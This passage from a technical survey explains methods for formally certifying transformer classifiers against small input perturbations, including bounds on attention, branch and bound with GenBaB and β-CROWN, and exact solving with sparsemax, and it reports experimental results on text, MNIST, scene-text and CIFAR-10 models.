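which ranges from −4 to 4, so the rule has no preference. This is no accident. If the verifier computes $l$ and $u$ from the same separate ranges of $q$ and $k$ that define the planes, the two ends always have equal size. The rule can make a real choice only with sharper information, for instance when earlier nonlinear layers have left lopsided bounds on how $q$ and $k$ depend on the input.

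The optimizing version adjusts every $\alpha$ by gradient descent, much as Huang and colleagues do, and stops when the lower bound on the margin turns positive. Liu and colleagues plotted this bound during the search for three problems from Yelp. In one, the search started at random with a much worse bound than the baseline's, but it proved robustness after about 100 steps and exceeded the baseline's bound after about 600. In another, the baseline failed to prove robustness, but the search succeeded after about 800 steps.

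Their evaluation covers 10 models, five each for SST and Yelp. For each dataset, four are standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and the fifth is TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained model with four layers. They tested each model on 140 tasks, 1,400 in total, in which one word's embedding could move by up to ε in the ℓ1 norm. The verifier searched for the largest ε for which it could prove the model robust.

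With one layer, both versions did about as well as the combined method of Shi and colleagues. With six layers, the rule certified radii up to 1.8 times as large, and the optimizer up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times. The rule did worse than the baseline on a few tasks for the deeper models, and the optimizer did worse on one task out of 1,400.

The average times per task, in seconds, show what the optimizer costs.

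| Model | SST: baseline | SST: rule | SST: optimizer | Yelp: baseline | Yelp: rule | Yelp: optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.7 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 78 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 673 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 175 |

The rule takes only 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the baseline. The optimizer takes 33 to 97 times as long, because each step repeats roughly one full run of the baseline. That ratio doesn't grow with depth, but the optimizer still took 974 seconds (about 16 minutes) for one word in one sentence.

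### Gains and costs side by side

| Method | Part of attention it tightens | Reported gain on text | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepT | Products and softmax, through shared noise terms | Average radius 28 times larger | Memory for the noise terms |
| Log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues | Softmax | Up to 2.2 points more sentences certified | Little beyond the older bounds |
| Mixed planes of Huang and colleagues | Products | Average radius 0.3% to 10% larger, depending on model and norm | Up to 100 s against 21 s at one radius |
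| BuFFeT, rule | Products | Radius up to 1.8 times as large | 1.1 to 1.7 times the baseline's time |
| BuFFeT, optimizer | Products | Radius up to 3.6 times as large | 33 to 97 times the baseline's time |

The gains can't be ranked from this table because the four teams verified different networks, though all used SST and three also used Yelp. Wei and colleagues also counted certified sentences at fixed radii, while the others looked for the largest radius they could certify. The mixed planes and BuFFeT's optimizer search the same family of planes in nearly the same way, so they show how much the set-up matters. The two papers don't cite each other, and one reports averages for networks of up to three layers while the other reports best cases for networks of up to six.

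Tighter bounds on softmax and tighter bounds on products are separate improvements, so a verifier can use both. Liu and colleagues tested the combination on a three-layer SST model at one fixed radius. Relative to the baseline, the average lower bound on the margin rose by 1.2% with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues, by 0.5% with BuFFeT's optimizer and by 1.6% with both. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, but both are small on this model. The gap between a product and the plane that bounds it grows with the widths of both factors' ranges, so either method would probably help more with deeper networks and larger perturbations.

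## What happens when these methods move from sentences to images?

A verifier built for sentences needs very little new mathematics to handle a vision transformer. Once the image patches are converted to tokens, the planes that bound products and the bounds on softmax apply unchanged. But an image has more tokens than the test sentences did, and an attacker can change all of them at once. Both differences loosen the bounds. The image tests described below all use networks far smaller than ViT-B/16.

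The step from pixels to tokens is linear, so it adds no approximation error. Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024), in *STR-Cert*, point out that this step is the same as a convolution whose filter is one patch wide and moves one patch at a time. A verifier for convolutional networks can therefore handle it with existing code.

### One word against every patch

Most of the language tests described so far perturbed only one or two word vectors, whereas an ℓ∞ perturbation of a photograph changes every patch. This difference affects the first attention layer, where each query or key still depends on a single token. The table gives the number of scores in one head, grouped by whether the query and the key can vary.

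| Input | Both vary | One varies | Neither varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-word sentence, one word perturbed | 1 | 62 | 961 |
| Photograph in ViT-B/16, all pixels perturbed | 38,416 | 392 | 1 |

The class token accounts for the last two entries in the photograph's row, because it starts as the same vector for every image.

The largest gap between a product and its plane is the width of one factor's range times the width of the other's, so the plane is exact if either factor is fixed. The query-key products therefore introduce approximation error into only one of the sentence's 1,024 scores, compared with 99% of the photograph's scores.

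The error also grows quickly with the radius. Suppose every query and key entry in a ViT-B/16 head can move by 0.1 in either direction. Each product's plane can then be off by up to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A score adds up 64 products and divides by 8, so its bound can be off by up to 0.32. Doubling the ranges raises this to 1.28. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so these errors become factors of about 1.4 and 3.6.

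Linear bounds also have less dependence to exploit in images. They help most when a query entry and a key entry depend on the same input. In the first block of a vision transformer, the query of one patch and the key of another share no pixels, so nothing can cancel within a single product. Linear bounds can still exploit dependence between the 64 products in a score, because all the query entries of a patch are functions of the same 768 pixel values.

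From the second layer on, a single perturbed word makes every position uncertain. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that their method can handle cases in which all positions vary. That is true of the later layers, but all the uncertainty still comes from one vector of 256 numbers. They left out tests with more than three perturbed words because the certified radii would have been too small to compare methods. An image perturbation can change far more than three positions at the input, so a verifier faces this difficulty from the first layer.

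### The arithmetic of scale

The number of attention scores in a network is the square of the number of tokens, times the number of heads, times the number of layers. For ViT-B/16 this gives

$$197^2 \times 12 \times 12 = 5{,}588{,}496.$$

The two vision transformers in the field's shared benchmark are tiny by comparison. Both take colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and have three heads per layer. One has two layers and splits each image into four 16-pixel patches, which makes five tokens with the class token. The other has three layers and uses 8-pixel patches, which makes 17 tokens. The table also includes a three-layer sentence classifier of the kind Shi and colleagues verified.

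| Network | Tokens | Attention scores | Input numbers that can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 5 | 150 | 3,072 |
| Tiny vision transformer, 8-pixel patches | 17 | 2,601 | 3,072 |
| Sentence classifier, one of 32 words perturbed | 32 | 12,288 | 256 |
| ViT-B/16 | 197 | 5,588,496 | 150,528 |

ViT-B/16 has about 37,000 times as many scores as the smaller benchmark model and about 2,100 times as many as the larger one. The sentence classifier has more scores than either benchmark model, but far fewer of its inputs can change.

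Each score in ViT-B/16 is a sum of 64 products, which gives the total of 358 million mentioned earlier. Multiplying the attention weights by the value vectors requires the same number of products again. With 8-pixel patches, the same photograph would have 785 tokens and nearly 16 times as many scores.

Memory is also a problem. In forward mode, a verifier stores a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound, both functions of the input, for every value in a layer. The sentence classifier has 32 × 256 values with 256 coefficients per bound, which take up 17 megabytes at four bytes per number. ViT-B/16 has 197 × 768 values with 150,528 coefficients per bound, which take up 182 gigabytes for one set of tokens. The scores of a single attention layer would need another 561 gigabytes. A backward pass can avoid storing all this by processing the values in batches, but it must repeat the calculation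 for each batch.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, identify the memory of a single graphics card as the practical limit on bound propagation, because standard implementations keep all the weights and coefficients on one card. They took two techniques used to train large models across many cards and adapted them to auto_LiRPA, the library of Xu and colleagues, and to the verifier built on it. Such techniques make it possible to compute bounds for larger networks, but they don't make the bounds tighter.

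### Layer normalization, GELU and depth

Three other features of a standard vision transformer loosen the bounds. One is the division in layer normalization, which can make the upper bounds very large. Shi and colleagues removed this division from their sentence classifiers, but ViT-B/16 has it in 25 places.

The division does set a hard limit of its own, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. Before the trained rescaling, the $d$ normalized entries of a token sum to zero and their squares sum to $d$ (ignoring a tiny constant that networks add to avoid dividing by zero). If one entry equals $z$, the others sum to $-z$, and their squares add up to at least $z^2/(d-1)$. It follows that

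$$z^2 + \frac{z^2}{d-1} \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |z| \le \sqrt{d-1}.$$

For the 768 entries of a ViT-B/16 token, the limit is about 27.7. It holds at every depth and for every perturbation radius, so the ranges can't grow indefinitely. But the entries have a typical size of 1, so a verifier that can only use this limit has lost almost all information about the image.

GELU causes smaller approximation errors than ReLU, but in far more places. At small radii, many ReLUs need no approximation because the sign of their input is certain. GELU is curved, so all 7.3 million evaluations in ViT-B/16 add some error, though very little where the curve is nearly straight.

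GELU can also be a practical obstacle. Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare their verifier with α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimizes the slopes of its lines, on the small language model BERT-tiny. The α-CROWN software had no rule for the error function inside GELU, so they replaced GELU with a similar function, $x$ times the sigmoid of $1.702x$. Proofs about the altered model don't cover the original, and the altered model classified only 90% of their test sentences correctly, compared with 100% for the original.

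All these errors compound with depth. Each attention layer multiplies uncertain quantities three times, so an image goes through six such multiplications in the smaller benchmark model, nine in the larger one and 36 in ViT-B/16.

### Attention on handwritten digits

Wei and colleagues found that the log-sum-exp softmax bounds brought only small gains on sentences but large gains on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits.

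The three networks, A_small, A_med and A_big, use attention but barely resemble vision transformers. They have no patches, residual connections or layer normalization. A dense layer first turns the whole image into 16, 144 or 256 numbers, which the network divides into two or four vectors. These vectors serve as tokens, although each depends on every pixel. The tokens pass through a single attention layer and then the output layer. A_small computes 8 attention scores, A_med 48 and A_big 64.

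Wei and colleagues trained all three networks on adversarial examples and ran the verifier on the first 500 test images. Each cell of the table gives the share certified with the older step-by-step softmax bounds, then the share certified with the best of the new bounds.

| Network | Test accuracy | Radius 4/256 | Radius 5/256 | Radius 6/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_small | 90.3% | 74.0% → 84.0% | 67.8% → 81.2% | 61.2% → 76.4% |
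| A_med | 97.4% | 60.0% → 84.6% | 30.0% → 71.6% | 11.0% → 46.0% |
| A_big | 98.3% | 42.0% → 70.8% | 13.0% → 41.2% | 1.6% → 11.6% |

A variant of the log-sum-exp lower bound gave the best results in all nine cases. It first finds the score whose range has the highest midpoint and subtracts it from all the others. Most of the differences are then negative, where the exponential is fairly flat and a chord fits it closely. The drawback is that a difference between two scores has a wider range than either score alone. In tests on random scores, the variant was better when one attention weight was much larger than the rest, and the original bound was better when the weights were more even.

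The new softmax bounds certified 10 to 15 points more digits for A_small, but at most 2.2 points more sentences for the text classifier of Wei and colleagues. The number of inputs that can change does not seem to explain this difference, because the sentence experiment perturbed the whole input of 800 numbers, compared with 784 pixels for the digits. The two networks also have exactly the same attention layer, so the difference must come from something else, such as what they learned or the radii in the tests.

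The larger networks are more accurate but harder to certify. At 6/256, the verifier certifies 76.4% of images for A_small and only 11.6% for A_big. Without attack results for the same networks, there is no way to tell how much of this difference comes from real fragility and how much from loose bounds. Wei and colleagues give running times only for their ensembles without attention, not for these networks.

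The other attempts to tighten the bounds offer less evidence about images. DeepT's 28-fold gain and the results for Huang and colleagues' mixed planes come from sentence classifiers trained on Yelp and SST. Huang and colleagues expect their method to have a larger advantage on bigger models, but they tested no more than three layers because of the limits of current techniques and their graphics cards.

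### Reading words in photographs

STR-Cert verifies networks for scene-text recognition, which read the words on street signs, number plates and similar objects. One of these networks is much closer to the original vision transformer. It is a small version of ViTSTR, a vision transformer that outputs a sequence of characters instead of a single class.

ViTSTR cuts a greyscale image of 20 by 100 pixels into 80 patches of 5 by 5 pixels. With the class token, that makes 81 tokens of width 128. The network has five encoder blocks and about 700,000 parameters. If queries and keys also have a total width of 128, attention multiplies about 4.2 million pairs of query and key entries. The largest of the MNIST networks has 1,024 such pairs, and ViT-B/16 has about 85 times as many as ViTSTR.

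Shao and colleagues made the same kind of simplifications as earlier researchers. Their normalization subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, and their MLP uses ReLU instead of GELU. They considered the published, pre-trained ViTSTR models too large to verify.

The verifier extends DeepPoly, using the planes of Shi and colleagues for products and the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues for softmax. Like DeepT, it also uses the fact that the attention weights in a row sum to one, but with linear bounds. It replaces the weight that has the widest range with one minus the sum of the others. For example, if the bounds on three weights are 0.4 to 0.9, 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, the last two sum to between 0.2 and 0.4, so the first must lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

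The replacement is linear, so it adds no error. In the earlier example with two attention weights, the output $10w_1 + 11w_2$ becomes $10 + w_2$. If $w_2$ lies between 0.12 and 0.88, the output lies between 10.12 and 10.88, which is the exact range. With 81 weights in a row, the benefit could be smaller, because the ranges of the other 80 weights add up. The output bounds were still considerably tighter on a synthetic network with up to 30 softmax inputs. The replacement never made a result worse in the experiments.

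A certificate from STR-Cert covers the whole word. For a six-letter word, the verifier must show that none of the six letters can change and that the end marker stays in place. The network chooses among 42 symbols at each position, so the proof involves 7 × 41 = 287 margins.

Shao and colleagues used adversarial training on 14.4 million synthetic word images, then tested their networks on six collections of real ones. From each collection they took the first 200 images that the network read correctly. The table gives the share of these images with a certificate, averaged over the six collections. The last two rows show older designs that combine convolutional layers with recurrent LSTM layers.

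| Network | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.003 | Radius 0.005 | Radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTSTR, 4 blocks | 97.1% | 72.2% | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| ViTSTR, 5 blocks | 96.9% | 71.2% | 55.4% | 25.8% |
| ViTSTR, 6 blocks | 92.5% | 61.1% | 43.3% | 18.1% |
| Convolutions and one LSTM | 96.8% | 72.7% | 39.5% | not tested |
| Convolutions and two LSTMs | 90.7% | 59.8% | 29.3% | not tested |

These radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the two smallest radii are less than one grey level, and 0.01 is about two and a half levels. The percentages exclude images the network misclassified, so the certified accuracy over all images is lower.

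These averages combine collections with very different results. At a radius of 0.005, the five-block transformer is certified on 74.5% of the images in IC13, which contains digital graphics, but on only 41.0% of those in IC15, which were taken by cameras in people's glasses as they moved around. Images that the network reads with high confidence are much easier to certify. The certified share approaches 100% among the most confident readings, which makes sense because they have larger margins and can tolerate looser bounds.

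Going from four blocks to five lowers the result by about one point or less at every radius, while going from five to six lowers it by between 4 and 12 points. Shao and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that build up from block to block. The three networks were trained separately, so a difference in their actual robustness could also contribute.

LSTMs can be harder to verify than attention. The five-block transformer took 14 seconds per image, compared with 49 and 92 seconds for the LSTM designs. Like attention, LSTMs multiply uncertain values, but they also read the image step by step, so a longer word effectively means a deeper network to verify. The transformer predicts all the characters in parallel, and its certified share falls less for long words.

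Adversarial training raised the certified share considerably. For the transformer, the best training radius was about 0.025. Beyond that, accuracy fell sharply and the certified share stopped rising.

To verify robustness to rotation, the standard approach with DeepPoly divides the range of angles into segments and encloses all the images in each segment in a box of pixel ranges. These boxes are so wide that the verifier has to split them many times. Shao and colleagues could not certify a single image in reasonable time and estimated that finer splitting could take weeks per image.

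### Language models in 2026

Some researchers have applied verification methods to language models as large as ViT-B/16. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 124 million parameters and almost the same dimensions as ViT-B/16, with 12 blocks, 12 heads per block and tokens of width 768. Zhang and colleagues studied whether GPT-2's predicted next word stays the same when every token of a short text can move slightly.

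The texts had eight tokens, so the model computed at most 9,216 attention scores, about 600 times fewer than ViT-B/16. The perturbation affects 8 × 768 = 6,144 numbers, and its two larger radii, 0.001 and 0.002, are only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest word substitution. The certified sets therefore contain no other text, whereas an ℓ∞ perturbation of one grey level covers an enormous number of real images.

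Bounding GPT-2 layer by layer did not work. Zhang and colleagues instead approximate the whole network by a linear function at the original input, using the derivatives of the output with respect to each input number. For GPT-2, they keep the derivatives for 128 of the 6,144 input numbers, and an error term covers everything else, including the network's curvature. They use this approximation for the 20 most likely next words and a cruder bound for the other 50,000 or so in the vocabulary.

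The table compares the share of texts that the method certifies with the share that withstood the attacks. BERT-tiny, which has two layers and 4.4 million parameters, classifies sentences as positive or negative.

| Radius | BERT-tiny: certified | BERT-tiny: withstood attacks | GPT-2: certified | GPT-2: withstood attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 98% | 92% | 96% |
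| 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 40% | 90% |

Certification took 0.7 seconds per sentence for BERT-tiny and about 22 seconds per text for GPT-2. These speeds would be remarkable for proofs, but the certificates are not proofs because their error terms come from sampling. For the 50,000 less likely words, for instance, Zhang and colleagues measure how far GPT-2's final internal vector moves under 20 sampled perturbations and multiply the result by a safety factor of 2.

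An earlier version used a factor of 1.5 and certified two texts, but an attack then changed the predicted word in both cases. With the larger factor, the researchers found no false certificates among 450 combinations of text and radius. They call their results sound, but checking a safety margin on examples can't guarantee soundness.

A provable alternative to sampling multiplies together limits on how much each layer can magnify a change. On a toy transformer with four layers, the proven error term for the last layer at radius 0.01 was 249, while the sampled one was 0.22. The proven bound is too large to be useful in practice, which explains why the method relies on sampling.

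The results about the first attention layer are full proofs. They establish whether the token that receives the most attention stays the same for every perturbation within the radius, which requires comparing scores but not bounding softmax. The method uses zonotopes that keep products of unknowns as separate terms, so multiplying queries by keys adds no error. The table gives the share of cases certified for GPT-2 at a radius of 0.001.

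| Method | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes with products | 70.2% | 47.9% (sampled error term) |
| Linear bounds, as in Shi and colleagues | 43.5% | 0.2% |
| Intervals | 52.3% | 26.9% |
| Withstood attacks | 72.7% | 78.1% |

The 0.2% is the most relevant figure for vision transformers. At the width of ViT-B/16, the linear bounds developed for small sentence classifiers prove almost nothing beyond the first layer, even with only eight tokens. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to how the bounds pass through softmax. Their own method also loses precision in wider networks. On the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 medium, it certified 41.1% of second-layer cases at half the radius, while 90.9% withstood attacks, and it took about 45 minutes per text.

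Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified parts of even larger language models, including Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. They studied the simplified networks that researchers train to imitate one layer of a language model in order to find out which concepts the layer responds to. They proved limits on how far these networks can differ from what they imitate. Each proof covers a single layer rather than the whole model, and none involves attention, because the simplified networks imitate either an MLP or the vector that passes from one block to the next.

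These proofs apply to sets built from samples. Ladner and Althoff replace words with synonyms, run the altered sentences through the model, and enclose the resulting vectors in a region. The proof holds for every point in that region, but some permitted combinations of synonyms may fall outside it. Ladner and Althoff would prefer to compute the region by passing the full set of sentences through the earlier layers, but existing verifiers can't do this for the whole model.

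They propose proving each block separately and then linking the proofs. Each block would have its own region of permitted inputs, and the verifier would show that one block's outputs always fall within the next block's region. Each region must therefore be large enough to contain the previous block's outputs. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the regions they could handle were still about five times too small.

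## Can splitting cases or exact solving settle what the bounds leave open?

When the lower bound on a margin is negative, a verifier can split the undecided case into smaller ones with tighter bounds, or pass the network's exact equations to a general-purpose solver. Either approach can in principle settle every case for a ReLU network, but neither is guaranteed to do so for softmax attention. Splitting has still produced many more proofs on very small vision transformers.

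### Splitting a ReLU

In an earlier example, $x$ lay between −1 and 3 and the output was $g = \text{ReLU}(x) + x$. Suppose the margin is $g + 1.5$. Its true minimum is 0.5, but backward linear bounds only show that $g$ is at least −2, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5 and the proof fails.

Splitting the range at $x = 0$ gives two cases. Below zero, the ReLU outputs 0, so the margin is $x + 1.5$, which is at least 0.5. Above zero, it outputs $x$, so the margin is $2x + 1.5$, which is at least 1.5. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete. One split removes all the approximation error because a ReLU is two straight pieces that meet at zero.

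Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, takes one, splits it and bounds each half. It discards any half with a positive bound and returns the rest to the list. If the list empties, the property holds. If an attack finds a misclassified image in any subproblem, the property is false and the search ends. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) showed that several published verifiers were special cases of this scheme. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) added a strategy for splitting ReLUs that worked on convolutional networks with high-dimensional inputs, where earlier methods often failed.

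A verifier could split the ranges of the pixels instead, but halving every range once would give $2^{3072}$ boxes for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes splitting ReLUs as far more efficient. Fixing the sign of one ReLU's input can also narrow the input ranges of other ReLUs until the signs of their inputs are certain, and *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that the verifier then never has to split those ReLUs.

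Splitting a ReLU deep in the network adds a condition on an internal value, such as $z \ge 0$, which ordinary bound propagation can't fully use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with multipliers. Suppose two inputs $x$ and $y$ lie between −1 and 1, the linear lower bound on the margin is $2x - y$, and a split requires $x - y \ge 0$. Ignoring the condition gives a minimum of −3, at $x = -1$ and $y = 1$, a point that violates it. But for any $\beta \ge 0$, the condition implies

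$$2x - y \;\ge\; 2x - y - \beta(x - y),$$

because the subtracted term is never negative. With $\beta = 1$ the right-hand side is just $x$, whose minimum is −1, and that is the exact answer under the condition. The verifier searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent, and every non-negative value it tries gives a sound bound.

The number of sign combinations is finite, so the splitting must eventually finish. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with their method, β-CROWN, is complete for ReLU networks. Branch and bound with plain CROWN is not complete, because it can't detect sign combinations that no input produces.

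Computing many quick bounds worked better than computing a few slow ones in a test on 100 problems for a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 branches per problem, took two minutes on average, and ran out of time on 3% of the problems, with a limit of one hour. An older verifier that used a linear programming solver for each bound examined about 1,000 branches per problem, took 39 minutes on average, and ran out of time on 36%.

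### Curved functions stay curved

Splitting the input range of the exponential, the reciprocal or the product in attention only tightens the linear bounds, because no split makes these functions linear on both halves. The table shows this for $e^s$ with $s$ between −1 and 1. The upper line joins the ends of the curve, and the lower line is tangent to the curve at the midpoint of the range.

| Range of $s$ | Lower line | Upper line | Area between the lines |
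|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | $1 + s$ | $1.54 + 1.18s$ | 1.09 |
| −1 to 0 | $0.91 + 0.61s$ | $1 + 0.63s$ | 0.08 |
| 0 to 1 | $0.82 + 1.65s$ | $1 + 1.72s$ | 0.21 |

Splitting at zero reduces the total area from 1.09 to 0.29, roughly a quarter of its original size. Another round of splits would again leave about a quarter of the remaining area, but the error never reaches zero.

Splitting tightens the bounds on products more slowly. For the earlier query entry in [1, 2] and key entry in [−1, 3], the plane could be off by up to 4, and splitting the key's range at 1 reduces this to 2 in each half. An attention score in ViT-B/16 is the sum of 64 such products, so if all contribute equally to the score's error, halving the gap for one product removes less than 1% of that error.

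### How GenBaB chooses its splits

Shi, Jin and colleagues extended branch and bound to curved functions in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024). Their method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines the multipliers of β-CROWN with adjustable slopes. It also makes the planes for products adjustable, using the same mixtures that Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues later used in 2026.

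GenBaB first tries to prove the property without splitting. If this fails, every internal value that feeds a nonlinear operation becomes a candidate for a split. In the vision transformers tested, these operations were ReLUs, exponentials, products, divisions, squares and square roots. One value may feed many operations. For example, a query entry multiplies a key entry from every token, so splitting the query entry's range tightens the bounds on all of those products.

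GenBaB chooses among the candidates by estimating the final bound that each split would give. A full bound calculation for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB updates the linear bounds only for the operations that the candidate feeds directly. It then skips the layers between the candidate and the image by replacing the candidate with a linear function of the pixels, stored during the first proof attempt, and computes an approximate bound on the margin. An earlier rule for ReLU networks saves time by dropping the linear terms at this stage, which makes its estimates less accurate.

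GenBaB looks up the split point in a table that it computes once for each network and can reuse for every image. For each range within −5 to 5, it tries possible split points and keeps the one that gives the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines. For products, it uses volume instead of area. In the exponential example, the best split point is about 0.16, which reduces the total area to 0.27, compared with 0.29 for a split at zero. Computing the table for a vision transformer took about 12 minutes.

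Each half of the split gets a narrower range for the chosen value, and a multiplier brings the condition, such as $s \le 0.16$, into the bound. To save time, GenBaB does not recalculate the ranges of the other internal values, so a split in an early layer leaves the ranges in later layers as wide as before. The search continues until no subproblem is left or time runs out.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of these choices on a small network with sine activations. Without splitting, the verifier proved 4 of 100 cases. The earlier scoring rule with splits at the midpoint raised this to 9, the new scoring rule to 56, and the table of split points to 60. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) presents a later method for speeding up branch and bound, which uses linear constraints to clip the subproblems. The method was also tested on a vision transformer with softmax.

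### Results on small vision transformers

The GenBaB team trained four vision transformers with one or two layers and three or six heads on CIFAR-10. They used adversarial training with a radius of 1/255 and verified the networks at the same radius. The networks' MLPs use ReLU instead of GELU.

The team excluded images that plain CROWN could already verify and images for which PGD found an adversarial example, then kept up to 100 of the rest per network. No sound verifier can therefore verify more images than the number kept. GenBaB could run for up to 300 seconds per image on one older consumer graphics card.

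| Network | Images left | DeepT | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB, all operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| Total | 300 | 2 | 22 | 235 | 242 |

Splitting raised the number of verified images from 22 to 242 and left 58 undecided after 300 seconds. The selection removed both the easiest images and those known to be vulnerable, so these totals are not certified accuracies.

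Nearly all of the improvement came from splitting the ReLUs in the MLPs, which verified 235 images on its own. Also splitting attention and the other curved operations verified only 7 more. The team did not report a run that split only the operations in attention, so the table doesn't show how much those splits would achieve alone. The table is weak evidence that splitting overcomes the loose bounds on attention.

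A standard vision transformer has no ReLUs, so GenBaB would have to split its GELUs, which are curved. On fully connected networks with GELU, GenBaB helped less as the networks grew. It raised the number of proofs from 44 to 82 out of 100 on a network with four layers of 100 units, but only from 27 to 39 with four layers of 500 units.

Shi and colleagues also tested splitting on the three MNIST attention networks of Wei and colleagues, using 500 digits and a radius of 0.02. For the middle network, A_med, splitting increased the number of verified digits from 388 to 455, close to the upper limit of 479, the number that withstood attacks. For A_big, it increased the number from 176 to 232, far below the 482 that withstood attacks. Wei and colleagues' softmax bounds had already verified 206 digits for A_big without splitting, so combining these bounds with splitting might verify more.

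A test by Rezazadeh and Davoodi suggests that better softmax bounds can help more than splitting. They gave α,β-CROWN up to 600 seconds per case on synthetic attention blocks with only four tokens.

| Attention block | Cases | α-CROWN, no splitting | Branch and bound | Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 16, radius 0.05 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Width 32, radius 0.03 | 24 | 6 | 7 | 12 |

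Vertex-Softmax, an exact bound for a row of attention weights, took less than 0.04 seconds per case, while branch and bound averaged between four and seven minutes. In each row of results, two of branch and bound's failures were memory or software errors. Even if both cases had succeeded, it would have had 14 and 9 proofs, fewer than Vertex-Softmax.

### Exact answers with sparsemax

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, took a different approach and replaced softmax with a function that an exact solver can handle. Sparsemax also turns scores into non-negative weights that sum to one, but it subtracts a threshold instead of using exponentials:

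$$p_i = \max(s_i - \tau,\; 0), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, sparsemax uses a threshold of 0.25 and gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As long as the same two tokens have positive weights, $p_1 = (s_1 - s_2 + 1)/2$, which is linear. Sparsemax is therefore piecewise linear, like a ReLU, and a solver can treat each piece as a separate case.

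Attention with sparsemax is still not piecewise linear as a whole because, as *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) points out, it multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. Liao and colleagues therefore wrote the network as a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, an optimization problem in which some variables are yes-or-no and the constraints may contain products of two variables.

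Their encoding follows the steps for computing sparsemax. To sort a row of $n$ scores, it uses an $n$-by-$n$ table of yes-or-no variables with exactly one "yes" in each row and column, which records where each score goes. With the scores in descending order $\hat{s}_1 \ge \hat{s}_2 \ge \dots$, the $k$-th score gets a positive weight exactly when

$$1 + k\hat{s}_k > \hat{s}_1 + \dots + \hat{s}_k.$$

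Another yes-or-no variable records whether this holds. The number of "yes" values, $m$, determines the threshold through the equation $m\tau = \hat{s}_1 + \dots + \hat{s}_m - 1$, which contains the product of $m$ and $\tau$. The solver, Gurobi, looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the network choose a wrong class. This gives the exact robust radius, up to numerical tolerances, rather than a yes or no at one chosen radius.

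Liao and colleagues sped up the search with two pre-processing heuristics. One calculates a range for each attention weight. A weight is lowest when its own score is at its minimum and all the others are at their maximum, and highest in the opposite case. These ranges were usually about a tenth as wide as the trivial range from 0 to 1. The other heuristic searches outward from the original input in steps, because adversarial examples tend to be close to it and smaller regions give tighter ranges. If time runs out, the completed steps still give a proven lower limit on the radius.

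The table gives averages for five inputs, some of which reached a one-hour time limit. Such solvers also use branch and bound, and the last column counts the subproblems they explored.

| Heuristics | Time | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,367 s | 9.3 million |
| Ranges for the weights | 950 s | 3.1 million |
| Outward search, steps of 0.005 | 278 s | 0.3 million |
| Both, steps of 0.01 | 223 s | 0.5 million |

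The data are measurements from drone recordings of highway traffic, not images. The network predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane, and in which direction. Each input describes one second of driving with ten time steps of 14 measurements, or 140 numbers. The verified transformer had one layer, two heads and about 1,600 units in all. It used ReLU in the MLP and layer normalization without the division. In the test of the heuristics, only the last time step could change, and the program still had about 2,500 yes-or-no variables and 700 quadratic constraints.

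Sparsemax did not reduce the one-layer transformer's accuracy on this task, which was 98.3% with sparsemax and 98.0% with softmax. But a proof for the sparsemax version doesn't cover the softmax version.

Liao and colleagues also compared the transformer with a fully connected network of similar size, which was slightly less accurate. They measured perturbations by the sum of the absolute changes. Of 60 inputs, the transformer had the larger robust radius on 26, the fully connected network had the larger on 32, and the two tied on 2. They then trained five networks of each type and tested each on 20 inputs at a radius of 0.01. The fully connected networks were robust in all 100 cases and the transformers in 69.

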